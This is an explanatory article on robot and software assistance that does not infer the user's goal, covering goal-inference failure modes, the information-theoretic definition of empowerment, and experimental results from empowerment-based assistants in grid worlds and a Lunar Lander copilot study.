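# Assistance without goal inference: empowerment, model-free shared autonomy and learned latent actions

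## Why an assistant might not infer the goal

In robotics and artificial intelligence, assistance means that an artificial agent (the assistant) helps a person (the user) do something the user has decided to do. The assistant usually doesn't know the user's goal at first. Most research addresses this with goal inference, in which the assistant observes what the user does, estimates the goal and helps with it. Other methods omit the estimate because of how goal inference works and where it fails.

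A robot arm steered by joystick is the standard case. The Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, has a hand that can move and turn in six independent ways, but a joystick has only two axes. The user therefore controls two of the six at a time and presses a button to switch between three modes. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the same mismatch for a two-axis stick and an arm with seven degrees of freedom. This mismatch makes simple tasks slow. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, note that people who have such arms generally do not try to eat with them, because it takes too much effort.

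Shared autonomy usually means that the user's input and the assistant's actions together control one system. In a common version, a robot arm moves at a weighted average of the velocity the user commands with a joystick and the velocity the assistant proposes. An assistant can also have its own body and work beside the user, like a robot that moves furniture out of the user's way.

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process. Its state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the pose of the arm and the position of the food. An action is something an agent can do in that state, such as a small movement of the hand. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and the process is called "Markov" because they depend only on the present state and action. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step (some authors minimise penalties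 instead), and a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Solving the process means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In assistance, the reward depends on the user's goal, which the assistant cannot observe, so Javdani and colleagues treat the goal as a hidden part of the state.

### Goal inference step by step

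To infer the goal, the assistant needs a goal set, the list of candidates it will consider. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding study, the set was three bites of food on a plate, and a camera on the robot's wrist located them at the start of each trial.

Inferring the goal also requires a model of the user that gives the probability P(u | x, g) of each input u the user might give in state x with goal g. The common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose inputs that serve their goal, and the probability of an input falls exponentially with the extra cost it brings. Javdani and colleagues wrote the cost function by hand. They made the cost constant far from a target and smaller near it, because they had observed that users move fast and steadily at first, then slow down to align the hand.

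The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after each input. It multiplies the old probability by P(u | x, g) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Only the user's own inputs should count as evidence. If the arm's motion counted too, the assistant would push towards a likely bite, treat the resulting motion as evidence for that bite, and become more confident without learning anything new from the user.

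A predict-then-act system waits until its confidence in one goal passes a threshold, then helps with that goal. In the feeding study, with only three bites to choose from, this took 29.4 seconds on average, and the system assisted for just 31% of the time. Javdani and colleagues proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all goals, weighted by their probabilities. The fork can then turn the right way and approach the plate before the system knows which bite the user wants. The feeding study's 23 participants, all able-bodied, speared the intended bite more often with this method than with predict-then-act or the joystick alone. In a separate grasping study, ten people finished faster and moved the stick less with the method, but they felt less in control, and one complained of "feeling it has a mind of its own".

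Recent work follows the same outline. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses the same Bayesian update, followed by blending, and calls this the standard pipeline. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), Fu, Xu and colleagues observe that most approaches still assume a fixed set of goals known in advance.

### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose a mug, a bowl and a folded napkin lie on a table, and the goal set contains only the mug and the bowl. The user wants the napkin, which lies somewhere beyond the mug. The assistant starts with even odds between the mug and the bowl. Each push of the stick is slightly odd for someone who wants the mug, but twice as likely as it would be for someone who wants the bowl, so each step doubles the odds in favor of the mug. The mug's probability rises to 67% after one step, 80% after two and 89% after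 three. After five steps the odds are 32 to 1, and the assistant assigns a probability of about 97% to the mug, even though the user wants the napkin.

The absolute size of the likelihoods does not affect the result. Each input could have probability 60% under B and 30% under D, or 2% and 1%, and B would still end up at 97%, because rescaling removes any factor common to both goals. Suppose the napkin, C, is added to the set with an equal starting probability, and each input is 50% likely from someone who wants the napkin and 2% likely from someone who wants the mug. The same five inputs then favour C over B by 25 to the fifth power, or nearly ten million to one. The original calculation could not reflect this evidence against the mug because it compared only B and D.

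Many systems also help more as their confidence in the goal rises. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), control passes from the user to the robot as the entropy of the goal estimate (its uncertainty, in bits) falls. In the napkin case, entropy drops from 1 bit to about 0.2, so such a rule would give the arm most of the control while it heads for the mug. Fu and colleagues use a more cautious system, which caps confidence in any goal at 95%, starts to help only above 80%, and even then gives the assistant a one-tenth share of the motion, which the user can override.

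Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. They therefore infer a second quantity alongside the goal, β, which measures how closely the user's behaviour follows what the goal would predict. At β = 0 every goal predicts the input equally well, so the assistant keeps its prior. They tested this with a simulated demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body, given to a robot that could consider only efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. Because none of these captured distance from the person, the estimate correctly spread almost evenly over all the candidates, at the lowest values of β. They acknowledge that a missing goal can look like ordinary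 noise if some listed goal explains the input fairly well. This is true of the napkin beyond the mug, at least for the first few steps.

### Three causes of failure

Goal inference can fail because the user's goal is missing from the set the assistant considers. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) name two other causes. There may be too many possible goals to identify the right one, or the assistant's model of the user may be wrong. Each problem needs a different fix, but the three are easy to confuse when the only visible symptom is an arm moving the wrong way.

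A large goal set mostly delays inference, and similarity between goals can add more delay than their number. If every input is twice as likely under the true goal as under each rival, reaching 95% confidence takes five steps with two goals and fifteen with a thousand. With two goals and a ratio of 1.1 instead of 2, it takes 31 steps. Large sets tend to contain many near-duplicates, and some goals, such as where to set down a cup, form a continuum. Small sets can have the same problem. In the feeding study, inputs toward three bites on one plate look alike until the fork is nearly there. More input from the user eventually helps if the task lasts long enough.

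More input does not help when the true goal lies outside the set, and it can make things worse, as in the napkin example. Many of the goals people have at home are missing from the set. Fu and colleagues give "throw the mustard" as an example of a possible goal that no designer would list. The assistant may also destroy the evidence it needs to infer the goal. In a simulated grid world that Du and colleagues built, an assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the square the user was trying to reach, and the user could then only stand and wait.

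A wrong model of the user can mislead the assistant even when the goal set is perfect. Someone who has not yet learned how the arm responds will push the stick in ways that make sense only given their mistaken expectations, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that this can lead the robot to the wrong goal. The assistant can also misjudge what the user was able to do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had, and finds that in the most extreme case the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. An assistant for a joystick arm could make this mistake if it ignored the control modes. It would take a purely horizontal movement as a sign that the user does not want to go down, even though the stick was in a mode that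 did not allow downward movement.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated users with biases such as optimism and short-sightedness, and had a robot infer their rewards (a goal is one simple kind of reward). When the robot treated a biased user as noisily rational, the results could be worse than if it had ignored the user's behaviour and kept its prior. When it modelled the bias correctly, it could learn more about the rewards of some biased users than about those of perfectly rational ones. For example, a rational driver may merge in the same way whatever speed they prefer, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals that preference.

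Hong and colleagues studied the same question with proofs. For any set of observed behaviour in a problem with continuous actions, they construct a user who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount but about whom the inference is badly wrong. The construction is adversarial because it alters the user's behaviour at exactly the observed points. Under a further assumption (roughly, that an action which loses appeal as some reward grows does not regain it later), the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the user model. Their experiments, with simulated biases and recorded human demonstrations, agree with this more optimistic result. A slightly wrong model is therefore probably tolerable, but a systematically wrong one may not be, and a designer cannot always tell which they have. In the grasping study of Javdani and colleagues, some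 real users pushed against the assistance. For one of them, the researchers checked what the help would have been with the goal known, and found that the user's inputs would still have opposed it at times. The hand-written cost function apparently described a different way of reaching the object from the user's.

### Helping without a goal estimate

Three families of methods do without a list of goals. Empowerment methods reward the assistant for increasing the user's control over the environment, measured by how many distinguishable future states the user's actions can bring about. In model-free shared autonomy, a copilot learns by trial and error to change the user's command before the system executes it. Latent action methods train a decoder on demonstrations to turn a simple input, such as a joystick position, into a full motion of a robot arm.

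Authors often call such methods "goal-agnostic" or "goal-free", and they mean at least three things by it. The weakest sense is that nobody writes down a set of goals in advance. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) calls its system goal-free on this ground, yet the system finds graspable objects with a camera and keeps a probability for each one, which it updates as the operator moves the arm. It still infers the goal, but from a list it builds automatically. This can work well. In a replay of 20 recorded manipulation steps, the estimate always fell within the correct set of grasp candidates. But if the camera pipeline rejects an object, that object is missing from the list, just as if a designer had forgotten to include it. Lists that come from vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, have a different weakness. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic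 Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) reports that their top candidates often switch back and forth.

In a stronger sense of not inferring the goal, the assistant computes no goal estimate at all. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, train a copilot to correct the user's command only as much as needed to satisfy constraints common to every task, such as not crashing. The copilot has no set of possible goals and assigns no probabilities to them. Its actions still depend on the user's goal, because users with different goals give it different commands to correct.

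In the strongest sense, a goal-agnostic assistant behaves the same way for any two users in the same position, even if their goals differ. The grid-world assistant of Du and colleagues fits this sense when it moves blocks only to widen the user's options, because it receives the positions of the user and the blocks but no information about the destination. The distinction between these senses matters in practice because a method can be goal-agnostic in the middle sense, with neither a goal set nor a goal estimate, and still contain a good deal of information about goals.

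Some information about the user's goal comes from the training reward. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) divides the reward into a general part, such as avoiding collisions, and feedback from the user, who might press a button once per trial to signal success or failure. This feedback depends on what the user wanted, even though no one has told the assistant what that was. The user's live input also carries information about the goal, and the copilot in the same system must learn to "implicitly decode" intent from the controls. Demonstrations can carry it too. A decoder trained only on reaching and pouring will produce motions for reaching and pouring, and Fu and colleagues class latent-action methods as goal-oriented.

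Assumptions about the user's goals can enter least visibly through the designer's choice of states and horizon. Du and colleagues measure the user's control by the states that can follow within T steps, where the designer sets T. A short horizon counts what the arm can reach immediately, while a long one also counts the far side of the room. If the state description omits whether a cup is upright, an assistant can knock the cup over without reducing measured control, even if the user wants the tea in it.

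## Empowerment as a measure of control

An assistant that widens a person's options needs a measure of how much control the person has. The usual choice is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv originally proposed in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general motive for animals and robots. They noticed that a bacterium with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank and a person with more money can all do more things. Othello players had similarly begun to value positions by the number of moves available. But a count of available actions is a poor measure of control, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues used information theory to deal with both problems.

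### The definition

For a variable S that takes each value s with probability p(s), the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

If someone is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, the entropy of their location is 2 bits, and it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which room they are in. If they are certain to be in the kitchen, the entropy is zero.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. For a person's action A and the state S that follows, it is

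I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. The value depends on how the person behaves. Someone who always walks to the kitchen leaves no uncertainty about where they will end up, so the mutual information is zero even if every door in the house is open.

To measure what the person could do, Klyubin and colleagues took the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the actions. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity, and here the environment is the channel. For a sequence of T actions that starts in state s, empowerment is

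E(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_T; S_T | s),

with the maximum taken over all probability distributions on action sequences. In the original definition S_T was the agent's own sensor reading after T steps, because Klyubin and colleagues wanted to count only control that the agent could perceive. Research on assistance often uses the state of the world instead.

The distribution that gives the maximum is used only to compute the value, and nobody has to act according to it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with an agent near a cliff. The option of jumping adds to the agent's empowerment, but an agent that maximises empowerment would not jump, because it would have little control after the fall. Of the states that its next actions could lead to, the agent moves to the one with the highest empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without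 Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the maximum with the mutual information for the person's actual behaviour, which it calls effective empowerment.

### Duplicate and unreliable actions

Suppose a user stands in a hall and has four actions, each of which always leads to a different room. The action determines the room, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the room. This entropy is largest when all four rooms are equally likely, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

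Now suppose two of the doors open into the same room. If the user picked each door a quarter of the time, they would enter the shared room half the time, and the entropy would be 1.5 bits. The entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, when each room has a probability of one third, with the shared room's third split between its two doors. The second door to the shared room adds nothing to this maximum. Du and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so the robot gains nothing by opening A, or by opening D once C is open.

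Noise also lowers the value. Let each of the four actions reach its own room with probability 0.9 and each of the other three rooms with probability 1/30. Using the actions equally often is still best, and H(S) is still 2 bits. But someone who knows the action is no longer sure of the room, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 3 × (1/30) log₂ (1/30) ≈ 0.63 bits.

Empowerment is therefore about 1.37 bits, less than it would be with three reliable doors. If the actions work only 70% of the time, it drops to 0.64 bits. If they work 25% of the time, the outcome probabilities are the same for every action, so empowerment is zero.

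An assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment would make all four doors reliable, which adds 0.63 bits, rather than add a fifth door that fails as often as the others, which adds only 0.28. Salge and Polani point out that errors in the assistant's model have the same effect as real noise. An assistant that has not yet learned what the user's actions do will underrate situations in which the user has plenty of control.

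### What the designer chooses

Whether two actions count as duplicates depends on what the state includes. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if the state includes only the visible page, but different results if it also includes the feeling in the hands.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, calculated the effect in an infinite grid. An agent can step in four directions or stay put, and in five moves it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits wherever it stands. Adding a box that the agent can push makes no difference if the state includes only the agent's position. If the state also includes the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach about 221 combinations of the two positions.

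This choice can change which kind of help an assistant ranks highest. Take the user with four reliable doors again, and suppose the assistant can either unlock a fifth room or hand over a remote control for a lamp. If the state includes only the user's room, unlocking the door raises empowerment to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, while the remote leaves it at 2. If the state also includes whether the lamp is on, the user with the remote can reach eight outcomes, or 3 bits, so the remote scores higher. If the lamp has 256 brightness levels and the state includes them all, the remote raises empowerment to 10 bits, and the assistant would have to offer 1,024 rooms to match it. The calculation does not depend on whether the user cares about the lamp. Salge and Polani acknowledge the general problem that the designer's model of a person's senses affects which of the person's abilities the robot will protect.

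Empowerment also depends on the horizon T. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits, which reflects only how many sides of a cell are open. With ten steps it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and cells close to the rest of the maze tended to score highest. But if the horizon were long enough to cross the whole maze, every cell would score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and empowerment would no longer distinguish dead ends from junctions. Salge and Polani expect that a robot using a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but could not recognise the value of a restriction whose benefits come much later, such as an environmental law.

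The designer must also decide whether the calculation should allow the user to react along the way. In the usual open-loop calculation, the user commits to the whole sequence of actions at the start. Suppose a northbound and a southbound train arrive at two platforms, assigned at random, and a board shows which is which. A traveller who has to pick a platform before seeing the board goes north or south by chance and has zero bits of control over the direction. In a closed-loop calculation, the traveller can read the board first and has one bit of control. Salge and Polani note that the open-loop version cannot account for people and robots reacting to each other within the horizon. This is a serious omission for assistance, because much of the benefit comes from such reactions.

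### Calculating the value

When there are few actions and states, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum to any accuracy required. It needs a table of P(s | a), the probability of each final state s after each action sequence a, and it starts by giving every sequence the same probability. From these it works out P(s), the overall probability of each final state. It then computes, for each sequence,

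D(a) = Σ P(s | a) log₂ [P(s | a) / P(s)],

which is large if the sequence leads to states that the others seldom reach. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power D(a), rescales the results to sum to one, and repeats until they settle.

With four doors, two of which lead to the same room, the algorithm reaches the best distribution in one round. At the start, the shared room has probability 1/2 and the other two rooms 1/4 each. D is therefore 1 bit for each door to the shared room and 2 bits for each of the other doors, so the algorithm doubles the weights of the doors to the shared room and quadruples the other weights. After rescaling, each door to the shared room has probability 1/6 and each of the other doors has probability 1/3.

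The table makes this impractical in larger problems. With five possible actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, nearly ten million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Every movable object also multiplies the number of states. A joystick and a robot arm have continuous positions, so no finite table exists unless someone divides the positions into cells.

Salge and Polani list several ways to approximate empowerment. One is to sample some of the action sequences, which works well only if the states are discrete and the dynamics deterministic. Others are to treat the environment near the current state as linear with Gaussian noise, or to train neural networks to estimate empowerment. Du and colleagues judged the existing methods too slow for an assistant that learns while a person uses it, and replaced empowerment with the variance of simulated final states.

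### Reachable states, average reward and goals

When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the grid and the maze, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states someone can reach. People often describe empowerment this way in general, but the description is wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose three of the user's actions lead reliably to three different rooms, while a fourth action leads with equal probability to any of those rooms or to a fourth room. The user can reach four rooms, and the logarithm of that count is 2 bits. Empowerment is 1.59 bits, barely more than the three reliable actions give by themselves, because the user can reach the fourth room only by luck.

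Turner and colleagues, who study whether artificial agents tend to seek power, use "power" for a different quantity, roughly the average reward, over many possible reward functions, that an agent could collect from a state by acting optimally. The two measures can disagree even in the hall with four doors. Suppose each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the user knows the rewards and chooses the best room. Three reliable doors give an average reward of 0.75. Four doors that work 90% of the time give 0.76, so they provide slightly more power but less empowerment (1.37 bits against 1.58). Entering a wrong room reduces power only a little because that room usually has some reward too, whereas empowerment measures only how well the action determines the result.

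Average reward also depends on which rewards the designer considers likely. If most of them concern the kitchen, unlocking the kitchen adds far more power than unlocking a cupboard, whereas empowerment counts the two the same. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity can't be clearly interpreted as an ability to attain goals, and they propose a measure based on how well a person could attain each of many possible goals.

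### From the agent's own control to the user's

For about a decade, most researchers used empowerment to motivate agents acting on their own behalf. Salge and Polani report that it makes simulated agents balance a pendulum and keep a bicycle upright without any reward for doing so. It also leads agents away from situations where they would break down, because an agent whose actions no longer have an effect has zero empowerment.

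An agent that maximizes its own empowerment has no particular reason to be helpful. It may avoid people because they are hard to predict, or compete with them because two agents cannot both fully control the same thing. To use empowerment for assistance, the designer must make the assistant choose actions that support someone else's control.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, did this for a computer-controlled companion in a simple dungeon game. For each possible action, the companion predicts what could happen next and computes a weighted sum of three expected values: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's own empowerment (0.2), and the capacity from the companion's actions to what the player senses (0.3). This last term, called transfer empowerment, keeps the companion where it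 can affect the player's situation. Without it, the companion would avoid narrow corridors, which restrict its own movement, and the player would leave it behind.

The companion shot enemies that threatened the player and tended to keep out of the player's way. When enemies threatened both of them and the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself before turning to the player's attacker. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed the scenarios, chose the weights by experiment and described the companion's behaviour qualitatively. They left the study of how human players experience the companion to future work.

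Getting this behaviour also took two repairs. The companion looked only two moves ahead, and in this game an injured player can act as well as a healthy one until the moment of death, so the companion ignored threats to any player with enough health to survive those two moves. Guckelsberger and colleagues made a character's actions fail more often in the companion's calculations as that character's health falls, so that every injury reduces empowerment. The companion also stayed out of the player's line of fire, because its predictions treated being shot by the player as being as likely as any other player action. They therefore removed player actions likely to kill the companion from those predictions. Both repairs are sensible, but they put assumptions about what players value and how they behave into a method that has no explicit goals. The player's sensor did the same, since it included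 health and whether the game was won or lost.

*New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), a later paper that reverses the principle to create opponents, says the companion method should work in games where progress towards a goal also gives the player more options and influence. This condition is plausible for a game in which players collect weapons and tools, but it is still an assumption about the player's goals.

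Salge and Polani extended the idea to robots in general. Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws forbid a robot to harm a person or allow harm through inaction, and require it to obey orders and protect itself. Robots cannot apply such laws directly because words like "harm" are ambiguous even to people. Salge and Polani suggested replacing the ban on harm with the person's empowerment, obedience with the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, and self-protection with the robot's own empowerment.

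Simulations of a robot and a person moving in a plane illustrate the proposal. In one, a laser beam blocks the person's way but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them pass, and low when the robot stands close to the person and obstructs them. If the robot is far from both the person and the beam, its exact position doesn't affect the person's empowerment, so this measure gives it no reason to return, but the capacity from the person to the robot does. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person. This capacity is high wherever the robot has a clear view and isn't so close that its safety mechanism shuts it down.

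The replacement for obedience does not require the robot to do what a person asks. A robot that always turned left when someone pointed right would score as well as one that turned right, because channel capacity depends on how reliably the robot responds and not on what the response is. Salge and Polani accept this and suggest that people could learn a robot's responses and use them as a simple command language. They also reversed the direction that transfer empowerment had in the dungeon game, because rewarding the robot for its influence on what a person senses could encourage it to take control away from that person.

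Salge and Polani could not settle how to combine the three values. If the person's empowerment always came first, the other two would rarely matter, because some action nearly always increases the person's empowerment slightly. There is no obvious way to choose the weights for a weighted sum. They conjecture that the person's empowerment might be enough if the horizon were long enough, since a robot that breaks down or ignores people cannot help them later. They did not test this, and they present the proposal as a proof of principle, not a complete account of ethical behaviour. A robot that followed it would not need to know the person's goal, but it would have to recognise the person and model what they can do, what they can sense and how the world responds.

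## Assistants rewarded for increasing the user's control

Salge and Polani tested their proposal only on simulated people. Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), and tested it with human players. To their knowledge, nobody had done this successfully before.

An AvE assistant learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward. Its reward at each step is

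R = R_original + c_emp × E(s_user).

R_original covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the user's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E(s_user) is the assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment in their current state, and the designer sets the weight c_emp. Suppose moving a crate lowers R_original by 3 points and gives the user one more bit of empowerment at each of the next ten steps. If later rewards count in full, the extra empowerment adds 5 points at c_emp = 0.5, so the robot moves the crate. At c_emp = 0.2 it adds 2 points, so the robot leaves the crate alone.

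AvE treats the user's movements as part of how the environment changes, so the assistant doesn't need to know the reasons for them, though it still needs to know what the user can do.

Du and colleagues want the user to remain the one who acts. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry the person through, and the researchers intend AvE to make the robot clear the path. The formula doesn't quite guarantee this, because a person carried to an open space also has high empowerment, and the reward depends on the state, not on how the person got there.

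### Variance in place of empowerment

Du and colleagues needed a faster substitute for empowerment in their study with people. From the current state, their program simulates N short sequences of T random actions and records the final state of each. The variance of these final states replaces E in the reward. They reasoned that if random actions lead to widely scattered states, the user probably has a lot of control.

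For a pendulum, whose empowerment is already known, the two measures follow a similar pattern. Both are highest when the pendulum stands upright and fairly low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. Du and colleagues left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work.

Higher variance doesn't always mean higher empowerment, because variance depends on the distance between outcomes, while empowerment depends on how many outcomes the user can tell apart and choose between. If a user's actions lead with equal probability to points 0 and 10 metres along a corridor, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. Four equally likely points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres have a variance of only 1.25 but an empowerment of 2 bits. Read literally, Du and colleagues' algorithm also pools all the coordinates into one list before it takes the variance. Ten simulations that all ended at the point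 (0, 10) would then score 25, even though their outcomes were identical.

Random outcomes cause a more serious problem, because empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known and variance does not. If a wheelchair moves one metre left or right exactly as its occupant commands, the variance of its position is 1. On ice, the same wheelchair might slide three metres left or right at random whatever the occupant does, which raises the variance to 9 but reduces the empowerment to zero. An assistant trained on the proxy would therefore choose the ice.

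The proxy therefore assumes that noise is small compared with the effects of actions and about equally strong in every state. Noise that adds the same variance everywhere doesn't change which states score highest. A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked how a wheelchair assistant would choose between a pedestrian crossing, which almost always leads to the other side of the road, and jaywalking, which has many possible outcomes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that uneven noise can distort the proxy. They also say that sampling needs more computation as the number of available actions grows, but that some useful applications, such as steadying a utensil, need only a few actions.

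### Moving blocks in a grid

The first experiment compared empowerment with goal inference, using a simulated user in a small grid. The user moves straight towards a goal square but cannot push the blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block to any open neighbouring square. It sees where the user and the blocks are, and assumes the user can step into any free square next to the user's own.

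The grid is small enough that the assistant doesn't need the variance proxy. Instead, it samples 1,000 possible trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. For comparison, Du and colleagues also tested the proxy and an "oracle" assistant that knows the goal.

In one layout, two blocks trap the user in a corner. In the other, the user starts in the centre with a block on each side. Each assistant had 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and a trial failed if the user had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The goal-inferring assistant started with either two candidate goals or every square in the grid as a candidate. Du and colleagues tested the two-candidate version both with and without the true goal in the set.

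| Assistant | Corner: success (mean steps) | Centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
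| Oracle | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when its list of goals was short and correct. Its user always succeeded and, in the centre, needed little more than half as many steps. When the list lacked the user's goal or was very long, the success rate in the centre fell by about half. The mean step counts understate these failures because Du and colleagues excluded failed trials. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the average for the longest list in the centre would be about 501 instead of 2.27.

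The failures occurred when an assistant that was wrong or unsure about the goal put a block on the true goal, and the user could only wait beside it. In this experiment, waiting gave the assistant no new information about the goal, so its probabilities stayed the same and it had no reason to move the block again. Both then stood still until the trial ended.

An empowerment-maximising assistant escapes this loop without finding out what the user wants. A block beside the user occupies a square they could otherwise enter, so moving it increases the number of states they can reach. Du and colleagues therefore say that the reward itself discourages blocking the user. The variance proxy is less reliable here, and its errors occasionally led the assistant to block the goal as well. The empowerment assistant's extra steps probably have a related cause, since it may first clear a block on the side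 away from the goal if that opens more of the grid.

The way this particular assistant inferred goals may partly explain the loop. People seldom stop next to a block for no reason. A user model that reflected this would give waiting a high probability if the goal lay under the block and a low one otherwise, so a few steps of waiting would identify the goal. That would help the assistant that considered every square, but not the one whose list omitted the true goal. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked how the assistant updated its probabilities.

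Another reviewer observed that in these experiments, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. A user trapped by blocks on all sides is close to the best case for empowerment, because almost any goal requires getting out. Du and colleagues chose the layouts for a similar reason, arguing that a trapped user needs help most. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later tested AvE on harder grids.

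### A copilot for a lunar lander

The second experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft with one main thruster and two side thrusters and tries to land it between two flags. The flags' position changes from game to game. The player fails if the lander crashes, flies off the screen or runs out of time. Most people find the game very hard because the lander moves fast and small errors build up.

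Du and colleagues added a copilot that could change the player's commands, building on the shared-autonomy system of Reddy and colleagues. The copilot received the lander's position, speed, tilt and rotation, the state of its ground sensors, and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. They trained it with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring.

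One version of the copilot received a reward for landing at the goal. The other received the same reward plus the variance bonus, computed from ten random simulations of where the lander might end up. Both copilots' rewards therefore depended on the player's goal, and the player's commands gave them clues about where that goal was. The experiment tests whether the bonus improves a copilot that already learns from successful landings, whereas the grid experiment tested goal-agnostic help on its own. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper made much the same point, calling the system a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance.

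Du and colleagues first used simulated pilots. They trained one that could see the flags and landed successfully 58.2% of the time by itself, then made four worse pilots from it. One did nothing. A "laggy" pilot repeated its previous action with probability 0.85, a "noisy" pilot took a wrong action with probability 0.3, and a "sensor" pilot steered left and right towards the goal but never fired the main thruster.

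| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the noisy pilot, which did worse with the ordinary copilot than with none. The laggy pilot did about as well with the bonus as without it (37.3% against 38.4%). Each figure is an average over ten training runs with different random seeds, using the copilot that worked best with that pilot. Du and colleagues also tried many values of c_emp, from 0.00001 to 10, and kept the best, 0.001. Choosing the best of many versions can slightly inflate a method's results, but it is unlikely to explain the noisy pilot's gain of 22 percentage points.

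### Twenty human players

The user study had 20 participants aged 21 to 49. Each practised for 25 games, then played 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first so that improvement with practice would not favour either one. The researchers had already trained both copilots for 500 games with the laggy pilot to save the players time, and training continued while each participant played.

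Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the copilot that had the bonus (standard deviations 9 and 7 percentage points). A difference this large and consistent would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). The bonus helped real players even though the initial training used the one simulated pilot it had not helped. The reported results do not include how often the same people landed without a copilot.

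It is also unclear how much the copilots learned from the people they were helping. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper doubted that 50 games could change a copilot much after 500 games with a simulated pilot, and suggested comparing the copilots before and after they had played with people. Without that comparison, the result is stronger evidence for the bonus than for learning alongside each user.

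The players also answered seven questions about the copilots on a scale from 1 to 7. With that many questions, one can easily show a difference by chance, so Du and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Only one difference remained significant. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus had made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007).

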